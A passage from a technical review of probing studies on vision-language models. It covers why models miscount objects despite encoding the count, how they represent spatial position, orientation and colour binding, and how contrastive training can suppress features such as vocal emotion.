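All counts are equally frequent in these sets, so always answering "ten" would give an average error of 5.0, and Qwen3-VL-8B's average error was higher than that.

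The comparison between the probe and the model is not entirely even, because the probe had 1,000 labelled examples of the task and the model had none. But the output layer is also a linear map, applied to the same last-step vector after rescaling, so it could in principle extract whatever the probe extracts.

### How the output layer can pick another number

For example, suppose the final vector is (x, 1), where x is −1 if the picture shows seven objects and 1 if it shows ten. The second entry is the same for every counting question. The output layer stores a vector for each token, say (−0.2, 0.5) for "7" and (0.2, 1) for "10", and the model outputs the token whose vector has the larger inner product with the final vector. With ten objects, "7" scores 0.3 and "10" scores 1.2. With seven objects, "7" scores 0.7 and "10" scores 0.8. The model answers "10" both times, although a probe that reads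 only x would always get the count right.

The score of "10" exceeds that of "7" by 0.4x + 0.5. The constant 0.5 favors "10" regardless of the picture, and the count has too little weight to cancel it. Tripling x or increasing its weight in the stored vectors would correct the answer for seven objects.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal found such preferences in the video models they tested. The number 10 made up 13.7% of answers. They also compared the single-token words "one" to "twenty", because two-digit numbers can span several tokens, which might distort the result. Whatever the true count, the most frequent choice was "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2.

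There is also evidence that the count has little influence on the answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) gave pictures of one to nine objects to four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe on the last token's activations to predict the true count and another to predict the model's own answer. Linear classifiers did well at both, but a probe that had to place all counts along a single line did not. The true count could be read from earlier layers than the answer, and the two probes relied on largely different directions. This comparison does not prove that the count and the answer are separate in the model, because two probes for the same target can also end up with different weights.

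*Counting Circuits* (2026) follows the count through the layers of one model by copying activations between pictures with different numbers of dots. Before layer 15, copying the activations at the image positions changed the answer, and in later layers, copying those at the last token did. The correct number became the top candidate for the next token only at layers 27 and 28.

A familiar number can displace the true one in those late layers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pictures that contradict a familiar count, as a drawing of a five-legged dog would. In 49.8% of the cases where a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar number, and 62.5% for the 7-billion one, a probe at some middle layer had put more than half of its probability on the true count. These probes are non-linear, so they show that the count was present but not that it was explicit.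 The other errors left no such clear trace and may have arisen earlier.

### Strong and weak models

Fu, Li and colleagues (*Numerosity VLM*, 2026) looked for where models that count well diverge from those that count badly. They generated 10,800 pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures, in six versions that vary size, spacing, texture, shape and colour. Seven models chose the number from a list. Accuracy ranged from 16% for InternVL3-1B to 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B. It depended far more on the model than on the version of the picture. Partial omega squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor explains, was 0.325 for the model and 0.005 for the version.

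Those models differ in both vision encoder and language model, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two, but linear probes can. The probes could read the number early in the vision encoder in both strong and weak models. In the late layers of the language model, the number was still readable in the strong models but less so in the weak ones. Weak models seem to lose the count before the output layer, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2 still have it there when they answer wrongly.

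### Covered area, clutter and small numbers

As in the driving scenes, a probe for number may be reading the area that the objects cover.

| Study | Counts | Could the probe use covered area? | Real images or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 0–120 (0–20 in Qwen3-VL) | Not total stone area, but black area follows the count | None |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | 1–9 | Yes | Photographs |
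| Khoshnoodi and Bargal | 1–20 | Clip length is the similar risk in video | Exercise videos |
| Fu, Li and colleagues | 1–100 | Yes | None |

Pang and colleagues added a varying number of white stones, so the total area of stones does not indicate how many are black. Fu, Li and colleagues made pictures in which the objects cover the same total area whatever their number. The models counted slightly better on these pictures than on the standard ones, perhaps because objects in small groups were larger. But Fu, Li and colleagues trained their probes only on dots of a fixed size. None of the four studies shows that a count probe works on still images when the count cannot be inferred from area, although the pictures for such a test already exist.

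Clutter probably explains one result. El-Shangiti and colleagues could predict a model's errors with a probe on its vision encoder, but they suspect the probe simply detects crowded pictures, where the model makes more errors.

In the exercise videos, longer clips contain more repetitions. For Cosmos-Reason2, predicting the count from clip length alone gave about twice the relative error of the probe (0.57 against 0.30). With clip length held constant, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the true count, while the model's answers had a correlation of 0.33.

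The animations all last four seconds, so the count can be inferred from their speed but not their length. At the settings Khoshnoodi and Bargal describe, a model also receives only 16 frames of each animation, which is less than one frame per repetition for counts above 16. The probe still came within one of the true count in over 90% of animations with 14 to 20 repetitions. It more likely recognised the pattern that each speed leaves in the frames, since it could hardly have relied on a tally of separate repetitions with so few frames. The exercise videos are therefore better evidence, especially for Cosmos-Reason2, which received a median of 57 frames per clip.

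The gap was widest at 14 to 20 repetitions in the exercise videos, so it is not limited to small numbers. For photographs, though, El-Shangiti and colleagues tested only up to nine objects.

### What corrections achieve

In the small example, a larger x corrected the answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues tried the equivalent in InternVL2-1B by adding the direction that leads from the model's answer to the true count. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 points on two others, while random directions did not help. The method can test whether the model uses the direction, but it can't be used to fix miscounting because it requires the right answer in advance. Adding a direction towards "seven" might also produce "seven" in a model whose activations didn't contain the true count.

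Their practical method uses a probe that predicts errors. When the probe predicts an error, the researchers tell the model its answer is wrong and ask again. This raised accuracy on the synthetic pictures by 5.3 points on average and by at most 15.6 (from 34.6% to 50.2% for InternVL2-4B). Much of the gain comes from the second attempt itself. Asking again every time, without the probe, did at least as well in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, including the one with the largest gain. The probe was most useful for the smallest model, which often did worse when asked again about every picture.

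A model can also keep its count outside its activations. Jia and colleagues let models place numbered tags on a picture and look at the result. Of the nine models tested on photographs with 2 to 10 objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B showed a statistically reliable gain in accuracy, from 65.6% to 78.9%. On images of dots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 36% to 50%, but GPT-5 mini, which places tags imprecisely, fell from 48% to 18%. Models that place tags precisely seem to count them. When the researchers secretly removed a tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it in 84% of runs.

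No tool reliably helped on photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left 38% of the objects untagged, and a better output layer would not help with objects it skipped. Step-by-step reasoning in words raised that model's accuracy on these photographs from 23% to 41%. But it lowered the number of dots Gemini 3.7 Flash could count reliably from 150 to 80, because in longer counts the model mostly estimated the number in each region and added up the estimates.

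Listing coordinates in text helps some models count and hurts others. According to the survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), models that first locate the objects often match or beat specialised counting systems. In tests by Jia and colleagues, listing coordinates raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on dots from 36% to 54% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 26%. Training may explain the difference. *Getting to the Point* (2026) fine-tunes models to point to objects before counting them, and the most accurate totals come from counting the coordinates the models produce.

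### Other visual tasks

Models also do worse than their activations would allow on tasks other than counting. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open vision-language models with direct readouts of their vision encoders on six tasks, including estimating depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The models did much worse than the readouts and often little better than guessing.

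Fu, Bonnen and colleagues tested three explanations, and the one that fits best is that the language model makes poor use of the visual information. Fine-tuning the language model improved the results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. The visual information doesn't seem to fade on its way through the model, since probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. The wording of the question doesn't seem to be the main problem either, because tuning up to ten extra prompt vectors helped only a little.

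Language models may miscount partly because they depend on names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models match shapes much better when the shapes have names, even though probes find enough information to match them in both cases. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The Go model failed in a similar way, since it had never learned which number word belongs to a board with 75 stones.

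The language model is not a bottleneck for every task, though. When Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted the exchange of information between patches in the vision encoders of three models, the language models largely made up for the loss (*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*).

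## Do models represent where things are and which way they face?

Swapping two objects in an image usually changes their spatial relation but not their count. "The cup is on the table" and "the table is on the cup" name the same objects and the same relation but describe different scenes. To tell them apart, a network needs to represent where each object is and what role it has in the relation. Studies from 2026 have looked for this information in captions, image patches and the language model's activations, with different results in each.

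### Relations in captions

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) tested text encoders with captions based on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have listed the objects and their relations. For each test, they changed one relation in a photograph's list and generated captions before and after the change, so that "A cup is on a table" became "A cup is beneath a table". They left the photographs unchanged, and their main results use only text. The results therefore show how CLIP, the best-known contrastive model, represents descriptions of scenes rather than the scenes themselves.

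CLIP represents a caption by the vector at its last token. Garg and Shani edited captions by replacing one relation with another. They trained a linear probe on the vectors of the original captions to identify which of 16 relations appeared at the place of the edit, then tested it on the vectors of the edited captions. The score is the share of cases in which the probe names the new relation, minus the share expected from guessing. They did the same for 12 colours.

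| Input to the probe | Relation (maximum 0.938) | Colour (maximum 0.917) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | 0.070 | 0.312 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.093 | 0.309 |
| Word counts only | 0.372 | 0.332 |
| Tokens of the edited word | 0.930 | 0.917 |

For relations, the summary vector does much worse than a bag of words, which is a count of the words in the caption. The bag of words is also far from perfect, because most captions have five sentences, each with its own relation, and word counts don't show which relation is in question. When the caption is only the edited sentence, word counts reach the maximum of 0.938 and the summary vector reaches 0.487. Caption length therefore explains only part of the loss. The summary vector keeps almost all the colour information in these short captions.

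The vector at the edited word's own tokens starts out as a code for the word, so the word should be easy to identify there. Garg and Shani agree that the near-perfect score at those tokens is not evidence of relational structure. To test for that structure, they swapped the two objects in a caption, such as the cup and the table, while keeping all the same words. A probe on the summary vector distinguished original captions from swapped ones with 57.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Even this small margin may be partly due to plausibility, since cups stand on tables more often than tables stand on cups.

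Contrastive training compares a picture only with the caption's summary vector. If that vector hardly changes when "beneath" replaces "on", the loss does little to train the vision encoder to distinguish the two arrangements.

### Positions in pictures

Vision encoders encode positions. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made pictures of three objects in a row or a column and trained linear probes on single patch vectors to tell whether a patch belonged to the first, second or third object. The probes were nearly perfect on new pictures. In rows, they also labeled the background patches above and below the left object "left", so the predictions formed vertical strips.

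A probe that read only a patch's own column would produce the same strips, because the objects always stood in the same three places. Cui and colleagues report that the encoder represents both absolute and relative position. Either would help explain why average pooling hid the truck's blinker in the driving scenes. Every picture has patches on the left and on the right, so their positions largely cancel in the average unless a patch vector also links its position to the object it shows.

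The language model uses these positions. Cui and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of the square on one side of another square. They then replaced the vectors in the left strip with vectors from the right strip of a second picture, and vice versa, while keeping the colours the same. The model answered with the colour of the square on the other side. Replacing only the patches that covered the squares did not reliably change the answer, so the background patches matter too.

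Cui and colleagues tested the same signal on 2,687 photographs of everyday scenes. They added the probes' directions to every patch vector, which amplifies the position signal without supplying the answer. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while adding random directions corrected 10% and 13%. The researchers chose the best strength for each picture, which raises both sets of figures, but the gains persisted when they chose the strength using separate pictures. Position is therefore explicit in these models' patch vectors, and the models use it.

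To represent a spatial relation, a model must also represent which object has which role. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that language models linearly attach location codes to the words for objects, and that intervening on these codes changes where the model treats an object as being. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) identifies a separate direction that encodes which object the question asks about and which is the reference.

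Whether an object is the one a question asks about depends on the question as well as the picture. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, trained a probe to detect this for questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" When the question came before the picture, the probe's accuracy rose from chance in early layers to a peak in the middle to late layers, but without the question it stayed at chance in every layer. Steering the model's activations along the difference between asked-about and other objects made it name the wrong object in nearly every spatial question. Probing a vision encoder for "the object above the square" would therefore miss information that the language model computes only when given the question.

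### Height mistaken for distance

A model can read an object's left-right position directly from the picture's columns, but it has to infer the object's distance from the camera. One clue is height in the picture, because objects on the ground usually appear higher the farther away they are. This clue fails for a lamp hanging close to the camera, which appears high even though it is near.

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, tested whether models confuse the two. They asked each question twice with the objects exchanged ("Is A to the left or right of B?", then "Is B to the left or right of A?") and subtracted the activations at the last token:

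δ = h(second question) − h(first question).

They reversed the sign of δ where needed so that all differences on one axis should point the same way, and measured coherence as the average cosine similarity between pairs of differences. A coherence of 1 means that exchanging the objects always moves the activations in the same direction. They also computed an overlap index from the average differences for "above", "below", "far" and "close":

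¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)].

The index is zero if height and distance are independent and positive if "above" is associated with "far". The last two columns of the table give accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench distance questions about indoor scenes, one for questions where the farther object is higher in the picture and the other for questions where it is lower.

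| Model | Left–right coherence | Above–below coherence | Near–far coherence | Overlap index | Farther object higher | Farther object lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 49.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 54.7% | 32.6% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 87.0% | 59.7% |

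In every model, near–far is the least coherent axis, and it overlaps with height. This weakness is hard to see in an overall score because the farther object is higher in 81% of the benchmark's distance questions and lower in only 11%. RoboRefer, which starts from NVILA-Lite-2B and adds more than 20 million training examples, has the most coherent axes, but more training does not always help. After fine-tuning on 2 million spatial examples, the accuracy gap of Qwen2.5-VL-3B grew from 22 to 37 percentage points.

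A common direction can exist even when coherence is low. If the average cosine between pairs of differences is c, a typical difference has a cosine of about √c with the direction they share. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B this gives 0.6 for left–right and 0.2 for near–far, so there is a near–far direction, but it accounts for little of each difference. As in the driving scenes, the direction may also partly represent the answer, since exchanging the objects also changes the answer from "left" to "right". The overlap between height and distance is harder to explain this way because the answer words differ, though ordinary text may associate "above" with "far".

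Photographs contain other clues to distance, such as size, so Min and colleagues also rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. There they could move an object up or down without changing its distance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. For Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger model, the figures were 0.95 and 0.88. The larger model still had a gap of 32 points on EmbSpatial-Bench, so its small gap in the tunnel does not carry over to ordinary scenes.

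### Left and right from contrastive training

CLIP's poor performance on relations could come from the contrastive loss or from the captions. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, separated the two with a toy dataset. Each picture is a row of ten pixels, mostly empty, and each object is a number in one pixel. The caption either names the object or says that one object is to the left of another. They trained a vision encoder and a text encoder from scratch with CLIP's loss. With 20 kinds of object, they used 15 in the two-object pictures and showed the other five only on their own.

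In the test, the model had to pick the right caption for pictures of two objects that had never appeared together in training. One of the candidate captions had the objects reversed. Accuracy became high once the training pairs included enough kinds of object. Showing each pair in more arrangements had little effect.

To find the mechanism, Yamamoto and colleagues reduced each encoder to one layer of attention. An attention head gives every pixel a score and takes most of its information from the pixel with the highest score. The part of the score that matters here has the form

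score = s(object) + g(position).

Suppose s is 2 for object 17 and 3 for object 19, and g rises by 2 with every pixel to the right. If 17 is in the third pixel and 19 in the sixth, 17 scores 8 and 19 scores 15. If they trade places, 17 scores 14 and 19 scores 9. The head gives the higher score to the object on the right both times. Other heads favour the object on the left, and from these heads together the encoder gets each object's identity and side. A model could memorise each pair if there were few kinds of object, but a slope in g that works for any pair becomes more useful as the number of kinds grows.

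Setting the position term to zero in the trained model lowered its accuracy to nearly 50%. The model could still identify which two objects were present but could no longer distinguish their order. The same mechanism appeared with pictures of four by four pixels, where the model reached 98% on unseen pairs. When captions could say either "left of" or "right of", a one-layer text encoder failed but a two-layer encoder succeeded.

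The contrastive loss can therefore teach left and right, at least when captions state the relation. Every two-object caption did so here, but web captions seldom mention position. Reversed captions were also common among the negatives. With ten pictures per ordered pair and batches of 50, a picture would appear in the same batch as its reversed caption roughly one time in five.

Comparing a picture's vector with a caption's vector is a weighted sum, so the relation can be read linearly. But the text encoder supplies new weights for each pair of objects, so this result does not show a single direction for "left".

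### Rotation to within three degrees

Language models are poor at judging how far an object has been turned. Several researchers have attributed this to the vision encoder, because training to match pictures with captions seldom requires knowing an object's angle. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) tested this explanation on the encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6 (CLIP), LLaVA-OneVision (SigLIP) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

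Each set of images consists of 180 or 360 versions of one photograph, rotated in steps of one degree. In some sets, only an object or a round patch showing a dog, a lizard or a train rotates, in front of a fixed background. For each version, all the encoder's patch vectors were joined end to end. In LLaVA-1.5, 576 patches with 1,024 numbers each give 589,824 features.

For each set, they then trained two ridge regressions on a random 80% of the versions, one to predict the sine of the angle and the other to predict the cosine, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The average error was below 3° in every set and below 1° in many. The models themselves did badly on the same pictures. For example, LLaVA-OneVision output "90°" for 149 of 180 rotations of one dog photograph.

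The regression refutes the claim that these encoders discard rotation, but it is much weaker evidence that they encode rotation explicitly. This is because the training set contains four-fifths of all whole-degree angles, so nearly every test picture has a training picture one degree away. If neighbouring angles produce the most similar features, copying the angle of the most similar training picture would give an error of about 1°.

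A good linear fit within one picture is also to be expected. As the picture turns, each feature varies smoothly and returns to its starting value after a full turn, so it can be written as a sum of waves. The slowest wave is made up of the same sine and cosine that the regression has to predict. With more than half a million features and at most 288 training pictures, there is ample freedom to choose weights that cancel the faster waves.

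Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state that if a network has enough features, a linear readout exists for almost any smooth property of the input, even when the weights are random. In their experiments, a probe on an untrained network with only 768 features still recovered 66% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Training the probe on one drawing style and testing it on another separated trained from untrained networks better. In that test, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions was 0.65 for the trained network and 0.23 for the untrained one. Gopinath and colleagues report neither an untrained baseline nor a test on a different object.

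Tests with different backgrounds gave mixed results. Regressors trained with a fixed background had errors of 78–97° when the background turned too, about as bad as guessing (90°). When both foreground and background turned during training, the error on new backgrounds of lines stayed below 4°. The readout can thus transfer to some new backgrounds, but the tests always kept the same dog, lizard or train in the foreground.

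Gopinath and colleagues suggest that models may fail because the signal is spread across so many features. They replaced a picture's features with those from the same picture turned by 9° until the regressor predicted 9°. This took at least 16,000 features in LLaVA-1.6, 20,000 in LLaVA-1.5, 128,000 in Qwen2.5-VL and 540,000 in LLaVA-OneVision. But turning a picture changes nearly every patch, and ridge regression tends to produce many small weights rather than a few large ones. The counts therefore reflect how widely this regressor spreads its weights and don't establish how many features a readout needs.

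A simpler obstacle may be that the language model would have to learn through attention how to combine patches by position, because the projector typically applies the same weights to every patch. The regressor has a separate weight for every feature at every patch position.

### Two results about different concepts

A concept that is present but not explicit would produce both the accurate regression and the seemingly contradictory result from driving scenes, where Theodoridis and colleagues could barely read a pedestrian's direction from pooled vectors. The regression probe received joined patches instead of pooled ones, and the two studies also tested their probes differently. Testing on new angles of the same picture shows only whether the information is present, while testing in a new town shows whether a readout works in new scenes.

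They also measured different concepts. Turning a photograph tilts every edge, so a network can detect the rotation without recognising anything. To tell whether a fish faces left or right, it has to distinguish the head from the tail. Rotating the fish by 180° in the picture reverses its direction but also turns it upside down, whereas a mirror image reverses its direction and keeps it upright. Rotation changes the content of individual patches and might survive average pooling, but Gopinath and colleagues did not test this.

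*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) comes closer to testing for one shared code, though for a third concept, the direction from which a camera views two objects. Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere and moved the camera around them while keeping their centres at the same pixels. A linear probe received the average of the patch vectors in a small square on each sphere. In scenes held out from training, it predicted the camera's direction with an average error of 2.7° for CLIP and 3.0° for SigLIP. For camera positions well outside the training range, the errors were 8.0° and 7.5°, while a small neural network that used only measured outlines and shadows was off by 63°.

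Ding also tested whether direction lies in one plane of the activations, shared by all scenes. All eight models had such a plane for the spheres, but with scanned household objects, each pair of objects had its own plane instead. A readout fitted to one pair was accurate to within a few degrees near the camera positions used for training and failed farther away. This is direct evidence that a readout can fit one scene well even when no single direction in the activations works across objects.

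Ding's experiment with scanned objects leaves open whether models represent which way an object faces. Ding turned each object at random, so a given camera direction might show the front of one mug and the back of the next. Recognising fronts would therefore not help a network with this task. Ding's readouts for spheres show that contrastive encoders can represent an angle explicitly when the visual clues are the same in every scene.

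### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers would need to render many kinds of object with a clear front, such as horses, cars, chairs and people, at every heading. The background, the object's position and size, and the tilt of the picture should vary independently of the heading, so that none of them predicts it. Researchers would then train a probe for heading on some kinds of object and test it on other kinds.

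If a model explicitly represents which way objects face, a probe trained on horses and cars should also work on chairs and people, and its error should fall as its training set includes more kinds of object. If the model represents direction differently for each kind of object, separate probes for horses and cars would succeed, but a probe trained on both would do no better than guessing on chairs. Running the same probes on an untrained encoder would show how much the network's width contributes to their accuracy. Comparing their accuracy on joined patches, region averages and a single average would show how much it depends on the arrangement of the patches.

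To attribute the result to a training objective, researchers would again need to compare encoders that differ only in their loss. To test whether a model uses the shared direction, they would add it to the activations. If the model does use it, its answer for a new kind of object should change from "left" to "right".

Kutluozen and colleagues released scenes drawn in two styles, with a facing direction for each person, but their published results cover only position. Training a probe on one style and testing it on the other would show whether it can still decode facing direction when appearance changes, though only for people.

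## Why does contrastive training ignore things that captions mention?

Yamamoto and colleagues' toy model learned left and right from captions that stated the relation and negatives that often included the reverse. Web captions also mention counts, colours and relations, but because of how the contrastive loss works, CLIP often fails to tell apart two captions that differ only in one of these.

### What a negative adds to the loss

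Suppose that a picture of three dogs has the caption "three dogs" and that the batch contains two negatives, "a red bus" and "a bowl of soup". Let the temperature τ be 0.1. A model that encodes only the kind of object might give the right caption a similarity of 1 and the other two a similarity of 0. Its loss on this picture is

L = −log [ e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 2e⁰) ] ≈ 0.0001.

The caption mentions the count, but encoding it could lower the loss by at most 0.0001. Now add a third negative, "two dogs". A model that is blind to count gives this caption a similarity of 1 as well, so

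L = −log [ e¹⁰ / (2e¹⁰ + 2e⁰) ] ≈ 0.69.

This loss is log 2, the value when the model gives two captions equal probability. Encoding the count even weakly removes most of it. If the similarity of "two dogs" falls to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.13, and at 0.5 it is below 0.01.

Each negative's effect on the weights follows the same pattern. The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity is p/τ, where p is the probability that the softmax assigns to that negative. The derivative is 0.00045 for "a red bus" in the first batch and 5 for "two dogs", about 11,000 times as large.

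Contrastive training teaches a model a concept when the model needs it to tell the matching caption from the negatives. The captions must therefore state the concept. If two captions both said only "dogs", representing the count wouldn't help the model separate them, and the loss would stay at 0.69, the value for guessing between two options. The direction a pedestrian is walking probably doesn't meet this requirement, since few captions mention it. The negatives must also agree with the matching caption in everything else. "Three dogs on a beach" and "two dogs in the snow" differ in count, but a model can tell them apart by the scene alone.

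Such negatives may be rare. If a caption like "two dogs" appeared in one batch in a thousand, encoding the count would lower the average loss by only about 0.0007. Real similarities are noisier than in this example, so a redundant clue can still help a little.

### Emotion in speech

In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) traces this idea to two papers from 2021. Chen, Luo and Li built datasets with competing features and found that a few bits of an easily learned feature could make a network learn other features less well or not at all, which is called feature suppression. Robinson and colleagues showed that minimising the InfoNCE loss itself produces the same tendency. Tonmoy asked whether the ordinary make-up of a training set can also suppress a feature, and whether adding data that mention the feature brings it back.

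The model in this study matches sounds with text. Training changes only the audio components added to a frozen vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. When Tonmoy added a large set of spoken words and read speech to the training data, the model's accuracy rose from 0.133 to 0.894 at recognising spoken keywords but fell from 0.348 to 0.211 at recognising emotion in a voice. In a set of single spoken words, the word alone is enough to tell a clip from nearly all others, so the tone of voice is redundant.

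Tonmoy then fine-tuned this model on several sets of clips.

| Fine-tuning data | Clips | Distinct captions | Emotion | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.211 | 0.894 |
| Actors speaking fixed sentences | 7,442 | 374 | 0.508 | 0.845 |
| Clips with captions that name emotion | 29,428 | 25,392 | 0.210 | 0.929 |
| The same clips, batched by similar scene | 29,428 | 25,392 | 0.222 | 0.931 |
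| The same clips, captions reduced to emotion | 29,428 | 16 | 0.310 | 0.903 |

In the first set, CREMA-D, 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions, so two captions often differ only in the emotion. Tonmoy collected the second set, which is four times as large, from existing sound libraries by searching for captions that name a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughter. Training on the second set for the same number of passes through the data lowered emotion accuracy by 0.0007. A typical caption in that set describes a man yelling with ducks nearby, and the ducks alone are enough to identify the clip.

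The last two rows use the same recordings as the row above them and change only what the model has to tell apart. Grouping clips with similar scenes into one batch made the captions in a batch more alike, but emotion accuracy did not rise above that of a control run with random batches (0.231). The captions still differed in small details of the scene. Tonmoy then replaced each caption with one of 16 short ones, such as one describing a person speaking in an angry tone. Emotion accuracy rose to 0.310, from 0.221 in a control run with the original captions, and the ranges over three runs did not overlap. Keyword accuracy fell slightly, so the competition between the two features runs in both directions.

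Tonmoy attributes the pattern to "collision", the share of clips whose exact caption also belongs to another clip in a random set of 128. Collision is 56% for the acted sentences and 4% for the collected clips. But identical captions name the same emotion, so a model cannot learn to distinguish emotions from them. The useful negatives must have the same sentence but a different emotion. Such negatives are common in a set with few distinct captions, which is probably why collision predicts the outcome.

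Reducing the captions to emotion changed the negatives, but it also removed everything else the model could have learned from the captions and made them more like the emotion names in the test. A cleaner experiment would keep the scene descriptions and add negatives with the same scene but a different emotion.

All results come from one model, and most of the comparisons, including those with the acted sentences and the original captions, are single runs. Like CREMA-D, the main test, RAVDESS, consists of actors speaking fixed sentences, so part of the gain from CREMA-D may come from that similarity. On IEMOCAP, a test with improvised speech, reducing the captions to the emotion alone raised accuracy only from 0.204 to 0.223.

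Tonmoy measured emotion by matching audio clips to the names of emotions. A low score could mean that the audio vector does not encode the emotion, or that it encodes it in a form that the comparison with text misses. Research on CLIP has separated these two possibilities for colour.

### Which colour belongs to which object

A picture of a red cube and a blue ball contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue cube and a red ball. Keeping track of which colour belongs to which object is called binding. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues tested binding in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (2022) by having models choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 63% when the swapped words were the two objects in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the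 grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard photograph collections and tested whether models could still find the right caption for each picture. Most models lost little accuracy. Because contrastive training uses the same task, the researchers argue that a model can reach a low loss while ignoring word order.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, studied CLIP's picture vectors and caption vectors separately. Using simple rendered scenes with two objects, they trained a linear probe for each shape to predict which of eight colours it had, and tested it on combinations that were not in the training set. The probes were 96% accurate on picture vectors and 100% on caption vectors. But when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption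 and one with the colours swapped, it was right 58% of the time.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing (12%), but about 50% is a better baseline, because a probe could name the right colour half the time from a vector that only listed the two colours in the scene. Their control is stricter still. They trained encoders from scratch to recognise which attributes are present without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders reached 66% for pictures and 85% for captions, so the result is strong for pictures and weaker for captions.

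Another experiment supports the result for pictures. The researchers filled scenes with green balls and red cubes and trained a linear classifier to detect whether one red ball was among them. The red ball shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other balls, so only the combination distinguishes it. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while a randomly initialised CLIP remained at chance. But accuracy at naming the colour of a particular shape from picture vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

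The picture and caption vectors can both contain the binding even if their inner product doesn't depend on it. For example, let b be 1 if the picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, and −1 if the colours are swapped, and let b′ be the same for the caption. Suppose the picture vector is (1, b, 0) and the caption vector is (1, 0, b′). A probe can read the binding from either vector, but their inner product is always 1 because b and b′ are in different positions. If a linear map swaps the last two entries of the caption vector, the inner product becomes 1 + b·b′, which is 2 for the right caption and 0 for the wrong one.

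Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a map. They left both encoders unchanged, multiplied each caption vector by a matrix A, and trained A using captions with the colours swapped. Accuracy at choosing the correct caption rose from 58% to 95%, and the cosine similarity between the weights of the picture probes and the caption probes rose from 0.20 to 0.75. In terms of the three tests, binding is explicit in both vectors for these scenes, but CLIP barely uses it when comparing the two.

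The gain was smaller on photographs. A map trained on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on the attribute test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues and from 63% to 82% on their relation test. The map also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

Captions outside these simple templates are harder to recover from CLIP's vectors. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023), Kamath, Hessel and Chang trained a large language model to reconstruct captions from their CLIP vectors. For captions with two objects and two adjectives, such as "an orange cat and a brown dog", the reconstruction was exactly right in 18% of cases with a small CLIP model and 24% with a larger one. It was never right for captions like "two cats and four dogs". Using a text encoder trained for reconstruction,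 they recovered 93% of captions overall, so a single vector has enough room for this information.

This test is much harder than naming one of eight colours, because every word has to be right and the captions contain unusual combinations, such as a crab lifting a rhino. An inexact reconstruction means the claim that CLIP's caption vectors encode binding explicitly is supported only for captions much simpler than those on the web, though it does not show that binding is absent.

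### Can a shared space hold binding at all?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the geometry of CLIP, which represents every picture and caption as a vector of length 1 and compares them by the angle between them. Their proof starts with a picture of two objects. Its vector should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from all others, and they derive that the best choice is the normalised sum of the two. Giving an object a colour should move its vector only a little, towards the vector for that colour's name. The vector for a red cube and a blue ball is then proportional to

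(1 − δ)(cube + ball) + p·red + q·blue,

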